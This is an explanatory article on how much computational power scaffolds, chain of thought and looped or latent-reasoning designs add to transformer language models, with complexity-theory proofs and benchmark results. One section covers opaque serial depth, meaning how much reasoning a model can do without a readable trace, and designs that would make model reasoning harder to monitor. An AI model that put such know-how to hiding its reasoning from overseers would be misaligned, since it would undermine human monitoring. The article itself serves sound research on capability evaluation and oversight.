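# How much computational power fixed scaffolds add to a language model

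## Models, scaffolds and what computational power means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, doing a limited amount of calculation for each small piece of text it produces. Most people use such a model through a larger program, called a scaffold or harness, which assembles the model's input, stores its output, runs tools such as a code interpreter, and determines when to call the model again. Even a simple scaffold of a few dozen lines, combined with a model, can carry out computations that the model could not complete in a single call. How much the scaffold adds depends on the features it provides and on how we define being able to carry out a computation.

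The question matters to people who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, argues that once a company deploys a model, users will inevitably build scaffolds to get more out of it, and that prompts alone are a poor way to find out what a model can do. If so, testing a model without a scaffold may understate the danger. Evaluators therefore use prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training to bring out a model's best performance, a practice called elicitation. They would like to know in advance how much a scaffold could change the result, and whether a capability that appears only with a scaffold belongs to the model or to the scaffold.

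### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Before a language model processes text, a separate step cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Essentially all large language models use a network design called the transformer, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes as a sequence of simple operations on lists of numbers.

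The network first turns each token into such a list, called a vector, and mixes in a code for the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. Every position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the network multiplies its query with the key of position i and of every earlier position, which gives one score per position. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one (the share of position j is exp(score j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials), and position i receives the sum of the values weighted by these shares. The second part, a small feed-forward network, then applies the same transformation to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability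 for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one.

A forward pass is one run of this kind, from input text to a prediction of the next token. The model's weights are the numbers that define the queries, keys, values and feed-forward rules. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards.

Computer hardware can work on all the positions in a layer at the same time, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. A longer input makes each layer wider but doesn't add layers. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. Serial depth can be much smaller than the total amount of work. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions in a row. A large team that adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, also performs 1,023 additions but finishes in 10 rounds.

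To produce more than one token, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again. The intermediate tokens that a model produces before its answer are called a chain of thought, and they become part of the input for every later pass. The input can grow only until it fills the model's context window, which is the longest text the model can take in during one forward pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

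### A scaffold as a loop

Even without a scaffold, something outside the network has to append each token and start the next pass. AISafety.info gives one definition of a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, which, read literally, would include this appending step. It is more useful to count the step as part of the model. The scaffold is then the program that gives the model a prompt, gets back a complete reply, and does something with it. Fine-tuning and other changes to the network's internals are not scaffolding.

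Here is a small scaffold in pseudocode:

```
notes = empty
while budget remains:
    prompt = instructions + task + last 2,000 words of notes
    reply  = model(prompt)
    if reply starts with "ANSWER":
        return the rest of reply
    if reply starts with "RUN":
        output = run the rest of reply as a program
        add reply and output to notes
    else:
        add reply to notes
return "no answer"
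```

Suppose the task is to find the largest payment in a long file of accounts. In the first round the notes are empty, and the model might reply with RUN and a short program that prints the column headings. The scaffold runs the program and stores the headings. In the second round the prompt includes the headings, and the model can reply with a program that searches the right column. In the third round the prompt includes the result, and the model can reply with ANSWER and the amount. The network has no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to store anything that carries over and put it back into the prompt.

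The line that builds the prompt is a simple context manager, the part of a scaffold that selects the text the model receives at each step. That text is the active context, and it can be far smaller than everything the scaffold has stored. After many rounds, the notes may run to a million words, but only the last 2,000 go into the prompt.

This is also a fixed scaffold. The number of rounds can vary, but the rules do not change with the problem or its length. If a programmer could rewrite the scaffold for each problem, they could write the solution into it, and the question of what scaffolds add would have a trivial answer. Real scaffolds are often more specialized than the one above. In 2023 the Voyager scaffold connected GPT-4 to the video game Minecraft through a programming interface, and the combination made diamond pickaxes from scratch, which people then considered very difficult for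 an AI without training on the game.

### Measuring computation

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input, usually written n. As n increases, the growth rate soon matters more than the speed of the machine. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes n² steps handles an input of size 60 in about four millionths of a second, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 36 years. Theorists call resource use polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Log n grows much more slowly, increasing by a constant amount each time n doubles. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 10 when n is a thousand and 20 when n is a million.

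The theory relies mainly on two idealized machines. One is the circuit, a network of gates without loops, in which each gate computes a single bit from the bits that feed into it. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its one input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, so depth is the circuit's version of serial depth. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length n requires a family of circuits, one for each n. Theorists usually require that a simple rule generate the whole family, so that answers that are hard to compute can't be built into the circuits in advance.

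The other idealized machine is the Turing machine. It has a finite list of rules and a tape of cells, and at each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. Its time is the number of steps it takes, and its memory is the number of cells it uses, not counting those that hold the input. A Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given enough time and tape. A system is Turing-complete if it can do the same, given unlimited time and memory.

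A complexity class is the set of problems that can be solved within some limit on these resources. By convention, the problems are yes-or-no questions. Five classes matter most for models and scaffolds.

| Class | Limit | A problem inside it |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with majority gates | Is the product of two n-digit numbers equal to a given third number? |
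| L | memory proportional to log n | Does any path connect two points in a network of two-way roads? |
| P | polynomial time | Does a given circuit output 1 on a given input? |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, however long it takes | Is a logical formula built from "for every" and "there is" true? |
| EXPTIME | time 2 to the power of a polynomial in n | Can White force a win from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board? |

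A machine in L has only logarithmic memory, but it takes only about 20 bits to mark one position in an input of a million symbols. The machine can therefore keep a fixed number of such positions and counters, though it cannot store a copy of its input. Chiang showed in *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) that a single forward pass of the model stays within TC0 under standard assumptions about numerical precision.

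Each class in the table contains the one above it. A machine with logarithmic memory can evaluate a constant-depth circuit by working backwards from the output gate, because it needs to store only one gate and one count per level. A machine with log n cells has only polynomially many possible states (counting the contents of its tape). If it returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so a machine that halts must do so in polynomial time. The same reasoning puts PSPACE inside EXPTIME. P lies inside PSPACE because a machine cannot fill more cells than it takes steps.

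### Which differences are proved

A class that contains another may still hold exactly the same problems. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used an argument called diagonalization to prove that programs given more time can solve more problems. The argument uses a machine D that takes the description of a program, runs the program on that description for a set number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within that number of steps can agree with D on every input, because the two disagree on the program's own description. Yet D needs only somewhat more time than the programs it runs. It follows that P is smaller than EXPTIME. The matching theorem for memory implies that L, and therefore TC0, is smaller than PSPACE.

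Nobody has proved that neighboring classes differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, report that it is open whether TC0 equals L, whether L equals P, and even whether TC0 equals P. It is also unknown whether P equals PSPACE and whether PSPACE equals EXPTIME. Since L differs from PSPACE, L must differ from P or P must differ from PSPACE, but the proof does not show which.

Claims about which questions are open need a date, because AI systems have been settling old questions in this field very quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released proofs that resolved 372 open problems, including a proof that random choices add nothing to what a machine with logarithmic memory can solve (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026). In November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP, which is an algebraic relative of the best-known open question in the field, whether P equals NP. (NP is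 the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. It lies between P and PSPACE, so a proof that P and NP differ would also separate P from PSPACE.) The VP result concerns circuits that only add and multiply, and Lance Fortnow judges in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. As of December 3, 2026, P versus NP remained open. A proof that the classes differ would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), every possible set of weights for a neural network.

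Most theorists nevertheless believe, with high but not complete confidence, that the classes in the table are all different. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the chance that P differs from NP at 96%. His estimate had been 97% until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that one central problem in NP takes exponential time, which many results in the field had assumed. It then fell to 95% before rising to 96% after the VP result.

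Whether a scaffold has been proven to add power depends on the complexity classes in the theorem. A device that takes a system from TC0 to all of P adds power only if TC0 and P differ, which nearly everyone believes but nobody has proved. A step from P to EXPTIME certainly adds power, because those two classes are known to differ.

### Two tasks, and three meanings of "can"

Two small tasks are enough to make most of these distinctions concrete.

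*The cups.* Five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row. The input is a list of n swaps, each of which names two positions whose cups change places. The task is to give the final order of the cups. From the order ABCDE, for instance, swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, and then swapping positions 2 and 5 gives BECDA. However long the list, there are only 120 possible final orders. (As a yes-or-no question: do the cups end up in the order in which they began?)

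In the two-strings task, the input is two strings of n characters each, separated by a divider. The goal is to say whether they are identical. They may differ in only one character, at any position.

The claim that a model can do the cups task could mean three things. It could be a claim about expressivity, meaning that some setting of the weights makes the network give the right order for every list of swaps, whatever its length. Nearly all theorems about transformers are of this kind. It could be a claim about learnability, meaning that training on examples finds such a setting and the resulting model follows the procedure reliably. Training could instead find weights that handle lists of up to 20 swaps and fail on longer ones, even though better weights exist. Small error rates also matter, because a model that handles each swap correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, gets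 through 1,000 swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Finally, it could be a claim about performance within a budget, which is what a benchmark measures. For example, a particular model in a particular scaffold, limited to 50,000 tokens, might give the right order for 98 out of 100 lists of 1,000 swaps.

People often infer one of these claims from another, and most of these inferences are invalid. Impossibility results carry over from expressivity to learnability, because training cannot find weights that solve a problem at every length if no such weights exist. Showing that such weights exist, however, does not show that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the relation between the formal results and the behavior of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

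Expressivity theorems are even weaker evidence about what a model can do within a fixed budget, because they describe what happens as the input length n grows without limit, while a real context window is finite. Below any fixed length there are only finitely many inputs, and a large enough network could in principle store the answer to each one. An impossibility theorem of this kind therefore can't rule out that a model succeeds on every list of cups an evaluator has time to try. A proof that a problem can be solved in polynomial time doesn't guarantee practical success either, since a method that takes n²⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is useless in practice. Fortnow makes the same point about P and NP, which might be equal through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or might differ while neural networks still solve the cases people care about.

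## What one forward pass can compute

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in a row, however long its input is. Complexity theorists express this limit by placing the forward pass in the complexity class TC0. For real networks, researchers have begun to count the longest chain of operations directly.

### Why a forward pass stays within TC0

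The proof assumes that the number of layers does not depend on the input length n, and that the network stores each number in a fixed multiple of log n bits. To spread its attention evenly over n positions, a network has to represent shares of 1/n, which takes about log n bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a constant number of bits, the network cannot do this and its power drops to AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. Unlimited precision would make the network considerably stronger, but no hardware offers it.

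To prove the bound, one builds a constant-depth circuit that does the same calculation as the network. Most of the calculation needs only lookup tables. A number with c·log n bits has just n^c possible values, so a circuit can recognize each value with its own AND gate and combine the results with OR gates. The same method works for a function of two such numbers. Multiplication, division, exponentials and rounding therefore each need only constant depth and polynomial size.

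Adding n numbers at once is harder, because a table for all of them together would be exponentially large. Here the circuit can write each number as a tally, so that a 7 becomes seven wires carrying a 1. The values are at most polynomial in n, and so are the tallies. The sum is then the count of 1s in all the tallies together. A majority gate with some constant inputs added can test whether at least k of its wires carry a 1, and the circuit runs this test for every k in parallel. (Floating-point numbers cover a wider range and need a longer argument, with the same result.)

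Attention uses only addition, multiplication, division and table lookup. To get the queries, keys and values, the circuit multiplies vector entries by weights and adds the products. It multiplies and adds the entries of each query and key in the same way to get the scores, then looks up the exponential of every score. It divides each exponential by their sum, multiplies the results by the values and adds again. That takes perhaps a dozen stages of constant depth, however long the input is. The feed-forward step is simpler because it handles each position separately. It takes weighted sums of a vector's entries, replaces negative results with zero, and takes weighted sums again. If one layer has depth c, then L layers have depth cL, which is still constant.

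The bound is also close to tight. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a result showing that transformers of this kind can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with n.

### The cups and the class NC1

The two-strings task is well within this limit because a circuit can compare all n pairs of characters at once and combine the answers with a single AND gate. The cups task is different because each swap acts on the order left by the earlier swaps.

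The cups task is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1, which contains TC0 and is contained in L. NC1 consists of the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with depth proportional to log n, using gates with at most two inputs each. The cups task belongs to NC1 because consecutive swaps can be merged without knowing the current order of the cups. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 5 amounts to one rearrangement of the five positions, and a fixed table can list the result of combining any two of the 120 rearrangements. A circuit can merge neighboring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 1,024 swaps in 10 rounds.

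In 1986 David Barrington proved that the cups task is also as hard as anything in NC1. His construction translates a circuit into a list of moves. Each wire corresponds to a list that leaves the cups alone if the wire carries a 0 and moves all five cups around a cycle if it carries a 1. For an AND gate with input lists P and Q, one performs P, then Q, then P backwards, then Q backwards. If either wire carries a 0, everything cancels. If both carry a 1, the result, for well-chosen cycles, is again a cycle of all five cups. An extra fixed move at the end turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, which provides NOT gates. Each level of the circuit makes the list about four times longer, so a depth proportional to log n gives a list of polynomial length, and each cycle breaks down into four swaps. (Four cups would be too few, because after three nested uses of the trick they always end up where they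 began.)

A constant-depth circuit for the cups task would therefore give constant-depth circuits for every problem in NC1, making TC0 equal to NC1. Most theorists think the two classes differ, but proving it would also separate TC0 from L, which nobody has done. If they differ, then for any fixed transformer weights there are arbitrarily long lists of swaps that the model gets wrong in one forward pass. Letting the model write intermediate steps removes this limit.

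Letting the depth grow has the same effect. Xu and Sato (2026) proved in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that a transformer block applied about log n times to an input of length n can solve exactly the problems in TC1, which contains NC1 and is the log-depth counterpart of TC0. Their theorem allows a different network for each input length and vectors that grow polynomially with that length.

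Logarithms grow so slowly that this matters less in practice than the theorem might suggest. If each round of merging takes two layers, a 60-layer network can do 30 rounds, enough for about a billion swaps, far more than any context window holds. If a model of that size loses track of the cups after a few hundred swaps, it probably didn't learn to merge in pairs during training, since lack of depth is a poor explanation.

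Other problems seem to offer no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of logarithmic depth and polynomial size can solve this problem. For tasks like that, the number of consecutive operations in a forward pass matters.

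### Counting the depth of real networks

Brown-Cohen and his coauthors at Google DeepMind measure how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without leaving a readable trace. They treat an entire run of the model as one large circuit, in which the output of each forward pass feeds into the next, and mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size must stay polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise a huge lookup table could compute anything in very few steps. This definition avoids counting layers, since people disagree about what a layer is. For an ordinary transformer, the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

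Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. A small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU.

| Part of the network | Operations in a row | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply by a weight (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
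| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four products in pairs (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four products in pairs (2) | 3 |

The total is 9. The number of units has little effect on it. With eight units in each hidden layer, each of the two sums would take one more round, for a total of 11.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. The smallest, with about 1 billion weights, has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest, with 27 billion, has a depth of at most 11,662, so a 27-fold increase in size raises the depth by a factor of only 2.6. Input length has even less effect. For the smallest model the formula is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so filling the whole window of 32,768 tokens adds only 120. The logarithm appears because these gates combine two numbers at a time, while a majority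 gate in TC0 can take all its inputs at once. These figures are upper bounds because nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network.

In September 2026, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a variant of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. Several operations then fit into one gate, so their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Figures from the two measures are not comparable, since they differ even for the same network.

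More importantly, they change what counts as readable. Tokens qualify if the model learned their meaning by imitating human-made material, the developer has not added new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not disqualify them, even when it leaves the text garbled. The depth can therefore be calculated before a model is trained, but a low depth does not guarantee that people can follow what the model writes.

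By this measure, depth has grown slowly. Among the models with published weights that Sheffield and colleagues examined, depth rises roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they estimate that depth will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that.

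The paper acknowledges flaws in its count. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because every layer repeats a normalization procedure many times on just 16 numbers. These repetitions add about 12,200 to the length of one path through the circuit, but according to the paper, there is no apparent way they could support any reasoning.

### What models solve without written reasoning

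A model's depth limits what it can compute in one forward pass. To find out what trained models do within that limit, evaluators instruct a model to answer immediately and check that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a study from September 2026, applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks. In 31 of them the answer is a single token, so they are fair tests of one forward pass. The other six require longer answers, such as programs, whose tokens can carry intermediate results. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on several of the single-token benchmarks.

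| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles of the same kind) | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

Sudoku and KenKen usually require deductions that build on one another, so the low scores on them are consistent with a limit on serial depth. The scores don't prove that such a limit is the cause, because the model may have had less training in solving these grids without writing out the steps.

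The study also tried to summarize the results as a time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes. Astra's could barely be calculated, because the model scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The study added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and arrived at a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of that length, and concluded only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. That seems the safer reading, and the raw scores are better evidence of progress than the horizon.

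A smaller and less formal test varied the number of dependent steps directly. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 questions and put each to Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra always got it right, and Sol got it right 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question replaced Belgrade with the capital farthest downstream on the Danube, to 62% when it also replaced the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when it also replaced Ulm with Einstein's birthplace. Sol scored between 0% and 4% on these three versions. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle at most four or five steps when some of them need fairly obscure facts, and Sol two or three. The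 test has few questions and the estimates have no error bars, but memorized answers are unlikely to explain the results because he made up many of the questions himself.

Adding text that carries no information about the question can also help. In the Astra study, the evaluators added a line of filler to some prompts, made up of the numbers from 1 to N. Filler adds no layers, because the network processes it in the same forward pass, but it adds positions where the network can do extra work in parallel. On competition mathematics, filler raised accuracy by 2 percentage points with N = 10, by 6.5 with N = 50 and by 12.4 with N = 500, after which the gain leveled off. Gains on graduate-level science questions and on computing hash functions were below 5 points. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

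The prompts with filler also contained a sentence explaining it, but that sentence can't account for a gain that keeps rising with N. A lack of room for parallel computation seems to have partly limited Astra on mathematics. Filler does not raise the theoretical limit, though, because a constant-depth network with polynomially many extra positions is still in TC0.

### Whether frontier models still have bounded depth

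All of this assumes that information moves from one forward pass to the next mainly as text, and that each pass has a fixed number of steps. Some newer designs relax one or both assumptions.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* describes two small examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, for 44 layers' worth of computation, and Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192. Looping saves memory because the network stores each layer's weights only once, but every pass through a layer takes as much computation as a separate layer would. In some designs, the network sets the number of loops for each token, up to a fixed maximum. The depth is then still bounded by a constant, so the TC0 bound still holds. A looped transformer could exceed that bound only if the number of loops increased with the length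 of the input.

Latent reasoning increases opaque serial depth further. Coconut, a design from Meta, uses the network's final vector directly as the next input instead of producing a token, so 1,000 such steps have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single pass. A full-bandwidth transformer, proposed in August 2026, produces ordinary tokens but also passes a vector along with each one, so hidden computation can continue uninterrupted through the entire context window. If the smallest Gemma 3 model worked this way, its depth by Redwood's measure could reach about 64 million (1,954 for each of 32,768 tokens).

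Not every model that carries a hidden state from token to token has such a high depth. Mamba normally updates its state one token at a time, but a mathematically equivalent form computes the updates in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore give it only a moderately higher depth than a transformer.

A model's opaque serial depth can depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, released by Google DeepMind, drafts a block of text all at once and revises it in up to 48 rounds, passing both tokens and vectors from one round to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can read them. The model performed equally well when they reduced each vector to its eight likeliest tokens,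 which supports the lower figure. Whether the vectors are readable matters for oversight but not for computational power, because the rounds run one after another either way.

In early September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in its Astra model. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor*). Their reply implies that OpenAI used some looping, although Raschka considers looping in Astra highly likely but unconfirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stated that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". TNW (2026) dates his reply to September 2 and quotes his aim of preventing "a race into unmonitorability".

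Taken at face value, the statement means that Astra's forward pass has bounded depth, which rules out anything like a full-bandwidth transformer running over thousands of tokens. Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it if those were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues consider this plausible, though OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. The statement does not cover later models or those of other companies.

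A two- or threefold increase in depth looks small beside the jump in what Astra solves without written reasoning. Subramani suggests that looping may help more than the added depth implies. A looped network runs the same layers again, so it can still retrieve a fact stored in its early layers when the need for that fact only emerges in a late layer, whereas an ordinary network has no second chance to look it up. Raschka attributes most of Astra's general performance to better training methods and data. No published experiment separates the two explanations, but under either one, a network's depth is a poor guide to how well the network uses it.

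### What internal loops leave to the scaffold

A network doesn't have to write down the steps it performs internally. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) calculates how much writing this avoids in one construction, where a looped transformer imitates a Turing machine. With L loops per token, the model needs only 1/L as many tokens, and a context window only 1/L as long, as the same construction without loops. The proof assumes that the input is already loaded into the network's memory in a suitable arrangement, and the paper's remarks about real models are conjectures.

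Even a small L could change which tasks need a scaffold. Suppose a task takes a million consecutive steps, and a model without loops writes one token for each. With a window of 256,000 tokens, the model cannot finish in a single reply, so a scaffold has to store intermediate results and call it again. With four loops per token, the same work takes 250,000 tokens, which just fits in the window. But a task of ten million steps would still need the scaffold, because a fixed number of loops increases the number of steps that fit only by a fixed factor.

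The saving can be much larger when many steps can run in parallel. In the constructions of Xu and Sato, a model that writes its steps evaluates a circuit one gate per token, while a looped model evaluates a whole level of gates in each loop. Adding 1,024 numbers would take about 1,023 written steps, or about 10 loops if the network is wide enough to hold all the partial sums.

Loops don't replace the scaffold's other work, such as running programs, fetching data and storing more text than the window can hold. They would also leave the scaffold fewer of the model's intermediate steps to check. In Zhou and Lu's construction, only every L-th state of the simulated machine appears as a token.

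## Writing intermediate steps

When a model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the first layer can use a result that took every layer of the network to compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. With 1,000 intermediate tokens, a 60-layer network can carry a result through about 60,000 layers in sequence, though each pass is still only 60 layers deep.

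Even without a scaffold, a model gains computational power by writing intermediate steps, so the fair baseline for a scaffold is a model that writes them.

### The cups, one swap at a time

In the cups task, the model can write down the order of the cups after every swap. Suppose its vocabulary has one token for each of the 120 orders, and the input lists four swaps: 1–2, 2–5, 1–3 and 4–5.

| Pass | Latest order | Swap retrieved | Token written |
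|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | 1–2 | BACDE |
| 2 | BACDE | 2–5 | BECDA |
| 3 | BECDA | 1–3 | CEBDA |
| 4 | CEBDA | 4–5 | CEBAD |

The latest order is easy to find because it is the last token in the text. Updating it is also easy, since there are 120 orders and 10 possible swaps, and a feed-forward network can store all 1,200 results in a fixed table. Retrieving the right swap is difficult because the network has to compute that it is on its third step and match this with the third item in the list.

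*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) solves this by counting with averages. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over a start marker and the tokens written so far. The marker has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0, so the average on step i is 1/i. The network computes the same kind of fraction for each swap in the input, then turns each fraction x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 if the fractions are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so the third swap gets the highest attention score on the third step.

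The proof assumes hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position (or splits it equally among tied positions). Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight.

The same method works for any machine that has a fixed amount of memory and reads its input once from left to right. Theorists call the problems that such machines solve regular languages. Another example is parity, which asks whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that n + 1 intermediate tokens are enough for every regular language.

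Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a close relative of the cups task, in which each input item is an arbitrary rearrangement of five elements. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five elements. When the chain listed the intermediate orders, even networks with few layers learned the task. As a control, the researchers used the intermediate orders as extra training targets but did not let the network read them back. This worked less well than the chain, so the extra targets do not explain the whole gain.

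### Simulating a Turing machine

One token is enough to record the order of five cups, but a Turing machine's tape can be arbitrarily long. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore record changes to the tape instead of the tape itself. Each token contains the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves.

For example, a machine that adds 1 to a binary number can work as follows. It moves right until it passes the last digit, then turns around. On the way back, it changes every 1 to a 0 until it reaches a 0, which it changes to a 1. Starting from 011 (three), it should produce 100 (four).

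| Step | Head at cell | Symbol there | Source of the symbol | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | input | seek, 0, right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | input | seek, 1, right |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | input | seek, 1, right |
| 4 | 4 | blank | beyond the input | carry, blank, left |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | token 3 | carry, 0, left |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | token 2 | carry, 0, left |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | token 1 | halt, 1, stay |

To write token 5, the network needs the machine's state and the symbol under the machine's head. It reads the state, "carry", from token 4. To read the symbol, it first has to find the head. The moves so far are right, right, right and left, which put the head two cells to the right of the start, at cell 3. An attention head computes the sum of these moves as an average, 2/4, and the network also gets the fraction 1/4 from counting its steps. The pair (2/4, 1/4) points in the same direction as (2,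 1), so scaling it to length one removes the division by 4.

Another attention head finds earlier steps at which the machine's head was at cell 3. If there are several, a small adjustment to the attention scores selects the latest, because later writes replace earlier ones. Here it retrieves token 3, which records that the machine wrote a 1. If there had been no match, the network would have used the input symbol at that cell, or a blank if the cell was beyond the end of the input. The feed-forward network stores the machine's rules as a table, and the entry for state "carry" and symbol 1 is "carry, 0, left", which becomes token 5.

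The model writes one token for each step of the machine and copies out the result after the machine halts. The weights and the number of layers depend on the machine being simulated but not on the length of the input. But the chain keeps every change, so the context window has to grow with the running time even when the machine uses little tape.

### How power grows with the number of steps

Let CoT(t(n)) stand for the problems that a fixed transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens on inputs of length n. TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine can solve within a given number of steps or tape cells, ignoring constant factors. Merrill and Sabharwal proved these general bounds:

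- TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))
- CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)
- CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors

The simulation just described gives the lower bound. The upper bounds come from running the transformer on an ordinary machine. A forward pass is in TC0 and therefore in L, so the machine can recompute each pass in logarithmic memory and needs to store only the tokens written so far, which gives the bound on memory. The bound on time follows from comparing each of the n + t(n) positions with all earlier ones, which takes at most (n + t(n))² comparisons of short numbers.

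| Intermediate tokens | What they are enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to log n | no known gain | L |
| proportional to n | all regular languages, and everything a Turing machine does in linear time | linear memory and roughly quadratic time |
| any polynomial in n | everything in P | P |

Later work has tightened the limit for logarithmic chains, and Kolaitis and Sengupta now place them in TC0, the same class as a single forward pass. Li and colleagues explain that this is because there are few possible chains. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(c·log n) chains of length c·log n, which is polynomial in n. A circuit can test all of them in parallel by checking whether each token is the one the network would have written next. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. Writing logarithmically many intermediate tokens, or about twenty for an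 input of a million, therefore doesn't enlarge the class of solvable problems, although it may still help a trained model.

With a linear chain, a model can solve the cups task, which it cannot solve in a single pass unless TC0 equals NC1. A linear chain is probably not enough to recognize every context-free language, the class whose grammars allow nested brackets. If it were, all of these languages could be parsed in roughly quadratic time, faster than by any method Merrill and Sabharwal knew of. A quadratic chain is enough to decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way roads.

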